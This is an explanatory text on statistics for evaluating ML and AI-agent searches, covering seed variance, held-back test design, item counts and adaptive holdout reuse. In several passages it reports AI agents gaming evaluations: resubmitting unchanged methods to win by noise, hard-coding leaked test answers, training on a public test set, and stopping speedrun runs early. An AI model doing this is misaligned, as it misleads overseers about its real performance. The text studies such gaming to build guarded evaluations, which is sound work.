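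Sometimes a standard deviation doesn't describe the runs well. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer screen, using five seeds per skill. The agents almost always recognized that a task was finished, but their success at finding the right place on the screen ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 between seeds. An earlier report of 0 successes in 14 attempts had come from the low end of that range. The mean alone would not show that the method sometimes works well and sometimes fails completely, which is a good reason to publish every run.

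### When pairing by seed helps

If the winner and the baseline run on the same seeds, the researcher can subtract their scores seed by seed and average the differences. The variance of that average is 2 × sd² × (1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between same-seed results, so the required number of seeds is the earlier figure multiplied by 1 − ρ.

| Correlation | To detect 1 standard deviation | To detect half of one |
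|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 19 pairs | 76 pairs |
| 0 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 13 |

A paired t-test needs two or three more pairs than the table gives. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives the same dependence on correlation for simulations of learning agents, where the seed determines the whole course of training.

The two arms' scores are likely to be correlated when the seed fixes something both arms face, such as the order of the training data or the levels of a game. A hard set of levels then lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes its effect. The correlation may vanish when the arms use their random numbers differently. For example, adding a layer to one network can shift every later random draw, so the same seed gives the two arms nothing in common. Hardware can also weaken the pairing. Metoyer found that runs with the same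 seed differed between types of processor, and therefore treated the arms as unpaired.

Using the same seeds for both arms requires no extra runs, so it is worth doing even when the correlation is unknown. Researchers should still choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing the results, because picking whichever gives the smaller p-value adds another selection step.

### Six finalists, three of which improved

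Metoyer's study shows that new seeds are useful but that the results can be hard to interpret. The study searched for a bonus reward that would help a learning agent solve small puzzles involving keys and doors. The search adjusted twelve numbers that set the bonus for events such as picking up an object or opening a door.

Random search and CMA-ES each tried 120 candidates. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws new candidates from a region it keeps shifting towards the best earlier ones. A candidate's score was the agent's success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over the course of training and over two puzzles with three seeds each. Metoyer then re-ran the top three candidates from each method on ten new seeds per puzzle.

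| Method and candidate | Search score | New seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES, 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES, 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search, 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search, 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search, 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist had outscored every random-search finalist. The new seeds reversed that order completely.

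Both methods chose their finalists for high scores, so the winner's curse should have lowered both sets' scores on average. Three candidates' scores did fall, but the other three rose, which can happen by chance. Judging by the seed-to-seed spread that Metoyer later measured for candidate 57, a change of about 0.05 in either direction would be ordinary here. The two smaller rises are within that range, and the largest is a little over twice 0.05.

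The three rises are also weaker evidence than three independent rises would be. All the random-search finalists ran on the same ten new seeds per puzzle, so a favourable set would have raised all three. The CMA-ES finalists ran on a different ten. Metoyer mentions this difference in seeds as a competing explanation and says that processor differences added noise, but tested neither. Running all six finalists on the same seeds would have prevented the choice of seeds from favouring one method.

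The re-run scores also determined the final winner of each search, so they were selection scores again. Candidate 113 overtook candidate 92 by only 0.009. If three finalists are equally good, picking the one with the best score on ten seeds inflates the winner's score by about 0.02 to 0.03 here. An unbiased estimate therefore needs another set of seeds, and Metoyer's final evaluation used 20 new ones per puzzle. Averaged over the two puzzles, candidate 113 scored 0.593, almost the same as its 0.596 in the re-run. Candidate 57 fell from 0.632 to 0.581, below its original search score. On the 20 shared seeds, the planned tests showed no advantage for the CMA-ES winner on either puzzle.

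### How much does an unchanged system seem to improve?

Another way to judge a measured gain is to run an unchanged system through the same procedure. Any improvement it shows is noise or a fault in the measurement. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains*, a study of self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for three rounds and counted the maths problems it started or stopped solving. They also ran a frozen copy through the same evaluation.

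Xu and colleagues tested a frozen model twice on the same 200 problems, taking one answer per problem each time. Between the two passes, the model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. The passes should have matched, because the temperature was set to zero and the model always took its most likely next token. The main cause of the changes was batching, where a server processes many requests together. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When Xu and colleagues instead estimated each problem's solve rate from 128 sampled answers, only one problem changed status.

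*WatchPoint* (2026) contains a similar control that arose naturally. Two versions of a web-programming agent were identical until their first attempt failed, so their first-attempt scores should have been equal at temperature zero. The scores differed on 27 of 50 projects, and 113 of 980 individual tasks switched between pass and fail. Repeated runs are therefore still needed at temperature zero.

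Xu and colleagues also checked a common measure of new ability. It counts a problem as newly reached if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. The frozen model "reached" 7 of 25 such problems from AIME, an American maths competition. It answered each of the seven correctly only once, so requiring two correct answers cut its rate to zero and seemed to fix the measure.

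That zero came from one comparison. Each training experiment had started by evaluating the untrained model, which gave eleven evaluations and 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across all the pairs, the untrained model's rate under the two-answer rule was 5.8%. One self-training run had scored 4.8% under the same rule, so it had shown no gain beyond noise. Four evaluations of the untrained model were too few to establish this, because the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four were used. With nine, the estimate stayed within 2 points of the figure from all eleven.

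They finally dropped the threshold and compared each problem's result with all 1,408 answers from the untrained model, using a statistical test that corrects for the number of problems. The frozen model then showed no false gains in eleven checks. Learning from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while self-training improved results on at most two. The control therefore removed most of the apparent gains from self-training but kept the real gains from learning from a stronger model.

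Researchers can apply the same idea to a search. They enter copies of the baseline as new candidates, give each a different seed and apply the usual selection rule. The winning copy's lead directly measures selection luck, without assuming that the noise is normally distributed. A full control takes as much compute as the search itself. A smaller version runs the baseline perhaps twenty times and simulates the selection by resampling those scores, although twenty runs provide little information about rare lucky results.

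### Agents that learn as they go

When an agent improves itself, a re-run with a new seed has to repeat the whole improvement process instead of re-testing the finished agent. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) made three complete runs of two methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on twelve groups of tasks. In both methods, a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and consults them later.

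The notes made results less repeatable in 17 of 24 comparisons with the same agent without memory. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8 when the agent used ReasoningBank. The widest gap overall was 10.4 points, on a group of only 48 tasks. Ye and colleagues explain that early luck affects which notes the agent writes, which then affect its later tasks.

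The individual comparisons are unreliable because each uses standard deviations from only three runs. The largest increase, a factor of seven, came from a group where the three baseline runs happened to agree to within one task out of 158. Averaging the variances over all twelve groups is more reliable, and gives a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points without memory, 2.0 with Agent Workflow Memory and 2.6 with ReasoningBank. The increase is fairly clear for ReasoningBank but could be chance for Agent Workflow Memory.

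On the WebArena benchmark as a whole, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory, with a p-value of 0.23. Working back from that p-value gives a run-to-run standard deviation of slightly over one point. Detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would then take roughly ten runs of each agent, instead of three.

More runs of the same kind would still not have revealed a larger problem, which is that the gain depended on task order. All of these runs used the standard order, which begins with easier tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the order, the gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. A new run should therefore redraw everything that will vary in use, including choices that the program's seed doesn't control.

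The direction of an effect can also depend on the seed. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on answers that agreed with its own majority vote, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on three seeds. Training on answers checked against the correct solution raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points every time. Similarly, when *Automating ML for Science* (2026) repeated an AI research agent's work on six scientific benchmarks, gains from routine engineering, such as switching to a stronger base network, appeared in every run, while gains that depended on a particular insight varied more.

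### Contests that require repeated runs

Some open competitions require repeated runs for a record. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. The February 2025 rules in Jordan (2024), *Modded-NanoGPT*, require enough run logs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is no higher than the target. Because the target is a fixed number, only the new recipe has seed noise. For the same error rates, the test therefore needs about half as many runs per recipe as a comparison between two noisy recipes.

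Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a track that counts training steps instead of time, cutting the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In another description of its speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect explains that a fixed script accepts a claim only if the mean loss of eight runs is below 3.27859. A recipe that exactly matched the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries, which implies a seed standard deviation of about 0.0013. Earlier models had exploited a looser procedure by adjusting the number of samples until the test passed and by stopping runs early.

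*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) used 31 runs to verify each of its latest records and reports the median time, since one slow machine can distort a mean. *Record submissions*, a documentation page for a similar contest, requires a gain of at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) as well as p < 0.01. The minimum gain matters because even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant with enough runs.

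Jordan's rule, as written, doesn't require the runs to come after the choice of recipe. Someone could run a hundred variants eight times each and submit the logs of the best. The p-value calculated from those eight runs would be too small, because the same runs were used to pick the winner.

### What more seeds cannot correct

As in the hundred-candidate example, running new seeds on the same items doesn't remove the luck that comes from which items were used. The harness comparison in *When the Critic Falls Behind* is a likely case. Over three seeds, Meta-Harness raised the average score from 51.1% to 57.8% on the tasks it had learned from, but on held-out tasks it averaged 38.0%, the same as the unmodified agent. With so few seeds, the held-out difference is uncertain by four or five points either way, but nothing in the repeated runs on the learned tasks suggested that the gain might not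 carry over.

Running more seeds also can't correct a systematic flaw in the evaluation. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model that learned from a stronger teacher also picked up the teacher's long-winded style. The share of its answers that exceeded the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, so the most effective training method appeared to be the most harmful. The same limit would have applied to every new seed.

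Repeats also cannot reveal a weakness that the test environment never triggers. The agent learned one of the door puzzles on all 20 new seeds when Metoyer's CMA-ES winner was the bonus. Metoyer then added an action that let the agent collect the bonus without making progress. After that change, the agent learned the puzzle on only 4 of 20 seeds, and the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

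## How should a held-back test be built, sized and guarded?

Scoring the winner on new items removes luck that rerunning it with new seeds does not. The items must not have been used in training, in the search or in choosing the winner, and the search must be unable to read their answers. The items should also resemble the cases that the claim covers, and there must be enough of them. If two systems disagree on 10% of items, a researcher needs about 314 items to detect a true difference of 5 points and about 1,960 to detect one of 2 points.

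### Four roles for the data

A search can use labelled data for four purposes.

| Role | Purpose | What the search may see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Candidates learn from these items | Everything |
| Search | Scores guide which candidates to keep and develop | Scores only |
| Choice | Scores decide between the finalists after the search stops | Nothing |
| Final test | Scores estimate the winner's performance | Nothing |

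Data used to choose a candidate cannot also give an unbiased score for it. *Strategist* (2026), which describes an agent that develops reasoning strategies for language models, divides its data into four sets. The agent reads up to 100 training items in full, sees only its overall score on a second set of 100, and never sees its results on a third set of 100. The second set guides the search and is also used, with the third, to choose the final strategy. The reported score comes from a fourth set of about 200 items. The agent also writes notes for later tasks, but only from the training items, so the notes cannot leak the hidden results.

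Ranking the finalists on a separate choice set is fairer than ranking them by their search scores, but picking the highest score brings back some of the winner's curse, as with Metoyer's re-runs. Suppose five finalists are equally good, any two of them disagree on 10% of items, and the choice set has 500 items. By the formula in the first section, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high on average, so the final test still needs its own items.

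The last two steps can run without the agent. In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark where AI agents write control programs for simulated environments, the agent has 128 practice episodes. A server then scores every working version of its program on 16 hidden cases and evaluates the best one on 32 others.

Whether a dataset is held back depends on how researchers use it, whatever they call it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten problems to fix in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, the agents proposed training methods for up to 48 hours and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks, but they never saw a further, held-out benchmark. For all ten problems, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model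 on the held-out benchmark. This is a proper held-back result because the held-out scores did not influence the leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues ran two further tests, one on open-ended conversations and one on larger models. For these, they picked whichever of the leading methods scored highest on the held-out benchmark, and they say the benchmark is validation data for this purpose. Their test is Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents situations that might provoke the bad behaviour and scores the resulting conversation. No choice depended on the Petri results, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every problem and conversation length.

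On the seven problems for which human researchers had submitted ideas, Chen and colleagues found that the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. But they warn that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the bias would have been about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The methods differed in quality, so the real bias was probably smaller.

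Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 runs for cheating, and 26 of those runs involved such resubmissions. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard. Averaging all the scores of an identical method on the leaderboard, instead of listing each one separately, would remove the incentive.

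### Splitting by item, source, time or task

A final test drawn at random from all the items measures performance on new items from familiar sources. If the winner will have to handle new sources, such as new hospitals or buildings, the researcher should hold back every item from some sources.

*On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which the ranking of two models reversed between validation and test. The paper uses ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot follows written instructions. ALFRED has a validation set in rooms that are absent from training, and a test set in yet other rooms. Kim and colleagues chose their model by its success in the unseen validation rooms, where it completed 13.8% of tasks and the best rival completed 12.55%. In the unseen test rooms, their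 model completed 8.57% and the rival 15.43%.

The validation lead was weak evidence, since retraining the same kind of model with another seed could change its success rate by 3 points. The deficit of almost 7 points on the test is harder to attribute to seeds. Kim and colleagues suspect that they had fitted their design choices to the look of the validation rooms. A test on new tasks in those same rooms would probably not have revealed this.

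Sources can overlap in more than one way. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains programs to predict whether an AI agent will succeed at a task, and tests them on agents left out of training. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the control program around the model, so a left-out agent may share its model with one training agent and its scaffold with another. *EarlyEval* therefore runs one test that excludes shared models and another that excludes shared scaffolds. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) is less strict, testing navigation agents on routes that the search had never used, but possibly in scenes that it had. Its results are therefore better evidence of how the agents perform on new routes than in new places.

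A split by time puts the newest items in the test. This suits any system that must predict the future, and it helps when a language model's original training data may have included the answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that many winning solutions to old data-science competitions are public, so their agents may partly have recalled solutions instead of inventing them. Using competitions that began after the model's training data ended would avoid this problem.

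A split by task holds back a whole type of problem. The held-out benchmarks of Chen and colleagues come close to this. For prompt injection, where someone plants orders to the model in a document or web page, the held-out benchmark moves from plain text to an agent that uses tools. But Chen and colleagues kept the underlying cause of the failure the same. A model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies when told to, so testing the second would not be a fair way to check a fix for the first.

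### Duplicates across the split

If a test item has a copy in the training data, a candidate can answer it from memory. Suppose 5% of test items have such copies, and a candidate that would otherwise score 70% gets all of them right. Its score rises by 1.5 points, which is more than many searches gain. Candidates that memorise well benefit most, so duplicates can also change the ranking.

Researchers should look for duplicates before splitting the data, matching on whatever identifies the underlying case. *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve programs that predict the properties of materials. The researchers screened outside data by source and simplified chemical formula before the agents could use it, because the same material can appear in two databases under different names. *HarnessForge* (2026), which trains agents together with the software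 around them, keeps the 3,800 items used for its search separate from the test and hides the test questions' identifiers.

Keeping the test answers in a separate file does not protect them if they are also on the internet. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their agents on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, and the agents beat the published record on 11. The researchers then read the winning code and had concerns about five of the 11. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, found the answers to the test questions and put them in a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. On another, the agents had trained on a public validation set that AIRS-Bench was using as its test.

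### Hidden answers and a separate evaluator

An agent that scores its own work can also inflate the result by accident. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that was predicting which of two chatbots people would prefer. Its scoring code stored the correct answers as words but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function found no matches and returned an error of zero, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were. A search that relied on this score would have permanently kept the faulty program as its best candidate. Rescoring the program on other splits with the same code would have given zero every time.

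A separate evaluator avoids this by taking the candidate's predictions and computing the score itself. Chen and colleagues kept the held-out data in a user account that only the evaluator could read. The agents submitted a model and got back overall scores. *MELD* (2026), a system of cooperating research agents, restores its protected scoring files before each evaluation, in case an agent has changed them. It also turns off network access for image and language candidates so they cannot look up the answers.

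Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how much such precautions help. They used one fixed split of each competition's labelled data, with 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. The agents saw only the training labels. For comparison, they also ran a version in which the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores.

The paper measured percentile rank, the agent's position on the competition's leaderboard on a scale from 0 to 100. It reports that the protected evaluation raised this rank by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though its table of averages implies slightly larger gains of 15.0 and 19.7. The unprotected version stopped improving, averaging 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, while the protected version rose from 71.8 to 76.0.

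Hambardzumyan and colleagues thought that inconsistent evaluation, not memorised data, had caused the decline in earlier long runs. To test this, they chose the final entry in two ways, first by its score on the search split and then by its score on the final 10%, which the search had never used. If the agents had overfitted the search split, choosing on it should have produced worse entries, especially late in the run. The choice of split made little difference, and test results kept improving with both.

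Their diagnosis therefore seems right for these runs. But the comparison changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the fixed splits or the outside scoring helped more. Schneider and colleagues found that new splits sometimes lead to better choices, which is a reason to suspect that the scoring helped more. The paper also warns that real overfitting may appear when agents have more computing time.

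The result also suggests that if labelled items are scarce, merging the choice set with the search set may do little harm. The final test still has to stay separate, because merging it with either set always biases the final estimate.

### Refitting the winner before the test

Holding data back leaves less for training. After the final choice, the researcher can recover some of that data by retraining the winner on the training, search and choice data together, then scoring it once on the test. This does not bias the score, because the test items are still unused. Zhang and Zhao's corrected protocol includes this step. Hambardzumyan and colleagues skipped it, so their winners trained on only 80% of the available labels and might have done better with all of them.

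In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI agents build scientific prediction models. The researchers fixed the test split before the agents began. After the agents finished, an automatic rule picked each agent's best reported model without using any test results. The researchers then took the training code from the agent's files, retrained the model on all the research data where necessary, and evaluated it on the untouched test set.

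If the winner is retrained on the training and validation data combined, the baseline needs the same retraining, or the winner will gain from having more data. Any setting that depended on validation scores, such as when to stop training, has to be fixed before retraining, because no validation data will be left. If the search only chose a prompt for a fixed model, there is nothing to retrain.

Ning and colleagues applied this procedure to both individual decisions and finished programs. Their agents ran separate searches for better input features, prediction models, representations of the chemical elements and training data. Seven searches made 701 attempts in total across ten prediction tasks. The agents saw only cross-validation scores, which come from training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, once for each fifth. Ning and colleagues then froze the winner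 of each search, retrained it on all the non-test data and scored it on the held-back items.

On nine of the ten tasks, the change that cross-validation favoured was also the best on the held-back test. The exception was a task about peeling thin layers off crystals, where the favoured change cut the baseline's average error from 42.85 to 38.79 in cross-validation but raised it from 25.53 to 26.11 on the held-back test. This does not prove that the choice was wrong, because the held-back test had only 128 items, while cross-validation used about 500. An unbiased estimate from a small sample can easily be further from the truth than a slightly biased one from a larger sample.

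A new representation of the elements was a clearer warning. Across six tasks, it improved the average cross-validation result by 1.4% but made the held-back result 3.0% worse. If Ning and colleagues had tested only a finished program that combined all the changes, larger gains from the others could have hidden this loss.

They later combined the best feature change with the best model change, which raised the average improvement on the six tasks from 19.0% to 26.3% on the same held-back items. They had got the idea for the combination partly from results on those items, so strictly the 26.3% is not an independent estimate. The bias is probably small, because they tried one combination, without tuning it, and it improved all six tasks.

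### How many items

Suppose the winner and the baseline both answer the same n items. An item counts as +1 if only the winner gets it right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy. If the two systems disagree on a share d of the items, each value has a variance of about d, so the measured difference has a standard error of √(d/n). As with seeds, a two-sided test at the 5% level succeeds 80% of the time if the true difference δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

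**n = 7.84 × d / δ²**

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the same formula with a slightly more exact variance. The table shows how many items this formula requires.

| Disagreement | To detect 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 157 | 980 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 314 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 628 | 3,920 | 15,680 |
| 40% | 1,255 | 7,840 | 31,360 |

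*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) emphasises that the formula does not include the test's difficulty. Difficulty would matter if the two systems answered different items. Two systems with about 75% accuracy would then need 1,176 items each to detect a 5-point difference, instead of 314 shared items. In 40 comparisons between real models, Kotawala found that pairing, where both models answer the same items, cut the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15.

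Many standard calculators give the sample size for two independent groups. A researcher may try to adjust that number by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the systems' answers, but with three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala checked, this gives about half the right number. In one example, the result was 515 items when the test needed 1,028.

To plan a test, a researcher can estimate the disagreement rate from the selection set. The expected gain should not come straight from the search, because the search score is inflated. With 10% disagreement, a test needs about 218 items to detect a gain of 6 points. If half of that gain was luck, the true gain is 3 points and the test needs about 871 items.

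If the test size is already fixed, the same formula gives the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, 2.80 × √(d/n). For the 200 test items in *Strategist*, that is 6.3 points at 10% disagreement. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports this figure separately for each comparison because the disagreement rate varies between pairs of systems.

A small test may be unable to rank its best systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark for routing decisions, has a test of 322 items. Any two of its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the items, or about 12. At the stricter 1% level that *PolyRoute* uses, the smallest detectable difference is also 3.6 points, so all 12 disagreements would have to favour the same system. The largest gap between the five is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, so even if two systems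 disagreed on 25% of them, the gap would have to be 34 points to be detectable, which is impossible because the gap cannot be larger than the disagreement.

Kotawala found that even MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, could not resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten. The formula assumes that items are independent, but questions on the same subject often aren't. If items come in groups of m and the correlation within groups is r, the required number of items is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For one pair of models, the lead came mostly from a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the required number from 432 to 13,621. When all nine pairs were adjusted for subject, the test could not resolve six of the gaps.

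The same problem affects tests that reuse one situation several times. The navigation test in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* has 216 episodes, made up of 72 routes with three sets of instructions each. If the correlation between episodes on the same route is 0.5, the 216 episodes provide only as much information as 108 independent ones.

The formula treats both systems as fixed. A claim about a training recipe must also account for seed noise, so *PolyRoute* recommends several training seeds to anyone reporting a gain of a few points.

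### Showing that the winner has not become worse elsewhere

Researchers often use a held-back test to check that a gain in one area has not caused a loss in another, but a test that finds no significant loss may be too small to detect one. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. The tests had 200 or 300 items each, and the paper notes that this check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although all ten lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points.

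Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would have been more sensitive. On the same 200 prompts, a paired test at the 5% level would detect a 9.5-point drop unless the models disagreed on nearly half of the prompts. The check did rule out a collapse in capability, which is all that Chen and colleagues claim, but it cannot show that capability stayed the same.

That claim needs a test that can rule out a drop larger than some acceptable size m. With a one-sided 5% level, an 80% chance of success and no true drop, the test needs 6.18 × d / m² items. At 10% disagreement (d = 0.10), ruling out a drop of more than 2 points takes about 1,546 items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses the same constant to show that two scores are equivalent in both directions. This gives about a 60% chance of success, rather than the 80% the paper reports, because the measured difference can be too large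 on either side. Reaching 80% takes a constant of 8.56, or about 2,141 items.

### What new items of the same kind cannot reveal

Testing on new items will not reveal that an evaluator rewards the wrong thing, because it makes the same mistake on every item. Hidden labels and a separate evaluator do not help if that evaluator is faulty.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, reports several faults in the software that connects agents to the computer, found by sending known actions through it. In one setup, a request to type "<" produced ">". The software for one model turned a request to scroll down into scrolling up in all six repetitions of the test. A search that used this software could have favoured agents that asked for the wrong direction. New seeds and held-back tasks run through the same software would have confirmed the gain.

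The developers found these faults by testing inputs with known results. They ran 94 actions five times each, found 11 that failed and corrected the software, after which all 470 runs passed. Other evaluators can be checked the same way, since correct answers should get full marks and random answers should do badly. In the chatbot-preference competition, one run with random predictions would have exposed the fault, because it too would have scored perfectly. Chen and colleagues also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it, partly to check that it measured the intended behaviour and not the model's confusion about the task.

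Reading the winning candidate also helps. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found the lookup table this way, though it had passed the benchmark's own test with a perfect score. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* excluded one search's winner from its held-back evaluation because that candidate contained a leak. New episodes might have leaked the same information.

A test from the same distribution also cannot show what happens when conditions change in use, which is why a different kind of test, such as Petri, is added. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. In another experiment, they accepted only methods that a language model judged novel. These matched or beat the ordinary methods on the benchmarks, but in the Petri audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

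A second kind of test can also have blind spots. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and judged the answers, so a kind of bad behaviour it does not recognise could go unnoticed in every conversation. Chen and colleagues also say they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model might well go through before release.

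## How often can a held-back test be used before it stops being independent?

Strictly speaking, a held-back test can be used once. Its score is unbiased only for candidates that its earlier results did not influence. Each further use gives the search some information about the test items, so the test gradually becomes a selection set. How quickly this happens depends on the number of items, the number of queries and how much each answer reveals. In the worst case, a few hundred exact scores can inflate a result by seven points on a test of 4,000 items. In practice, years of use and thousands of submissions have done little measurable harm to large tests whose users saw only scores.

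### How answers leak into later candidates

Suppose a search rewords a prompt, gains 0.4 points on the test and keeps the new wording. Some of that gain is luck with these particular items, and it carries over to every later version. Selecting by score has therefore partly fitted the prompt to the test items, even though the search never had access to them.

If a researcher writes down K candidates before seeing any score, no candidate can build on another's lucky score. The largest error among them then grows roughly as √(ln K / n), where n is the number of test items. Mania and colleagues point out that the error can grow as fast as √(K/n) when candidates depend on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that produces this faster growth on a test with yes-or-no answers.

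1. Submit K lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each item, submit the majority answer of the lists that were kept.

Each list that survives step 2 is right slightly more often than chance on these items, and the vote combines these small advantages. On new items, the final submission is right only half the time. The table shows how far above 50% the final submission and the best single random list are expected to score on a test of 4,000 items.

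| Random lists | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 400 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 11.1 |

Only the last submission uses earlier answers, so a single round of adaptation can be enough to ruin a test. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result. If m questions are fixed in advance, the number of items needed to answer them grows with log m. If the questions depend on earlier answers and the answers are exact averages, the number can grow in proportion to m.

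The same thing can happen to a careful analyst. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a second paper by the same team, simulates one. The data had 10,000 variables and random labels, split into 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-back items. The analyst picked variables that correlated with the label in the training data, and used the held-back data only to guard against overfitting, by dropping any variable whose correlation there was too small or had the opposite sign. The classifier then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated variables that remained. It scored over 63% on the held-back items, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on random labels.

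### Thresholdout: answer from the training data when possible

The second paper proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-back items. The analyst chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget. The program then follows these steps for each candidate.

1. It scores the candidate on the training items and on the held-back items.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the result with the gap between the two scores.
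3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-back score with fresh noise added, and deducts one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a candidate scores 83% in training and 81% on the held-back items, the reported score would usually be 83%. If another scores 92% in training and 81% on the held-back items, the reported score would be something like 80.7%, and the budget would shrink by one.

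The training score contains no information about the held-back items, so an answer at step 3 reveals only that the gap is small. An answer at step 4 reveals more, so it uses up budget. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that changing any one item barely changes the probabilities of the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that this keeps the held-back average close to the true average, even for candidates based on earlier answers.

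In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. The analyst's classifier had essentially no advantage on the held-back items, although the threshold could make the reported accuracy up to 4 points off. When 20 of the variables carried a weak real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The proof allows a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, but it requires a very large test. For 100 questions, at most ten of which reveal overfitting, the theorem requires about 14 million held-back items to keep errors within 10 points with 95% confidence. Giving each question its own fresh test would take about 41,500 items in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their simulation used less noise than the proof requires.

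*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) tightened the guarantees for methods that add noise to answers, but still found that these methods beat simple splitting only with large datasets and many rounds. The paper proposes an alternative called Guess and Check, in which the analyst uses any method to produce an estimate and a margin of error, and the program checks them against a held-back set. If the guess passes, the analyst learns only that it passed. If it fails, the analyst gets a rounded answer from the held-back set, and later guesses face a stricter check. In the experiments, Guess and Check beat simple splitting even at modest sample sizes, because it's mainly failed guesses that make later checks stricter.

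### The Ladder: report only improvements

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where entrants submit predictions and the server scores them. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a minimum step, the server publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. With a best score of 80.0% and a step of 0.5 points, the server reports 80.0% for a submission that scores 80.3% and 81.0% for one that scores 80.9%.

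An entrant therefore learns almost nothing from a failed submission. This defeats the voting attack, which relies on knowing which of many random lists scored slightly above average. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight are expected to set a new record, even without a minimum step, so the attacker has few lists to combine.

Blum and Hardt prove that, for K submissions and n test examples, the error of the published best score is at most on the order of the cube root of log(Kn)/n. This bound rises very slowly with K, whereas the error under exact scoring can grow as the square root of K. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, since entrants don't get accurate scores for submissions that fail to beat it.

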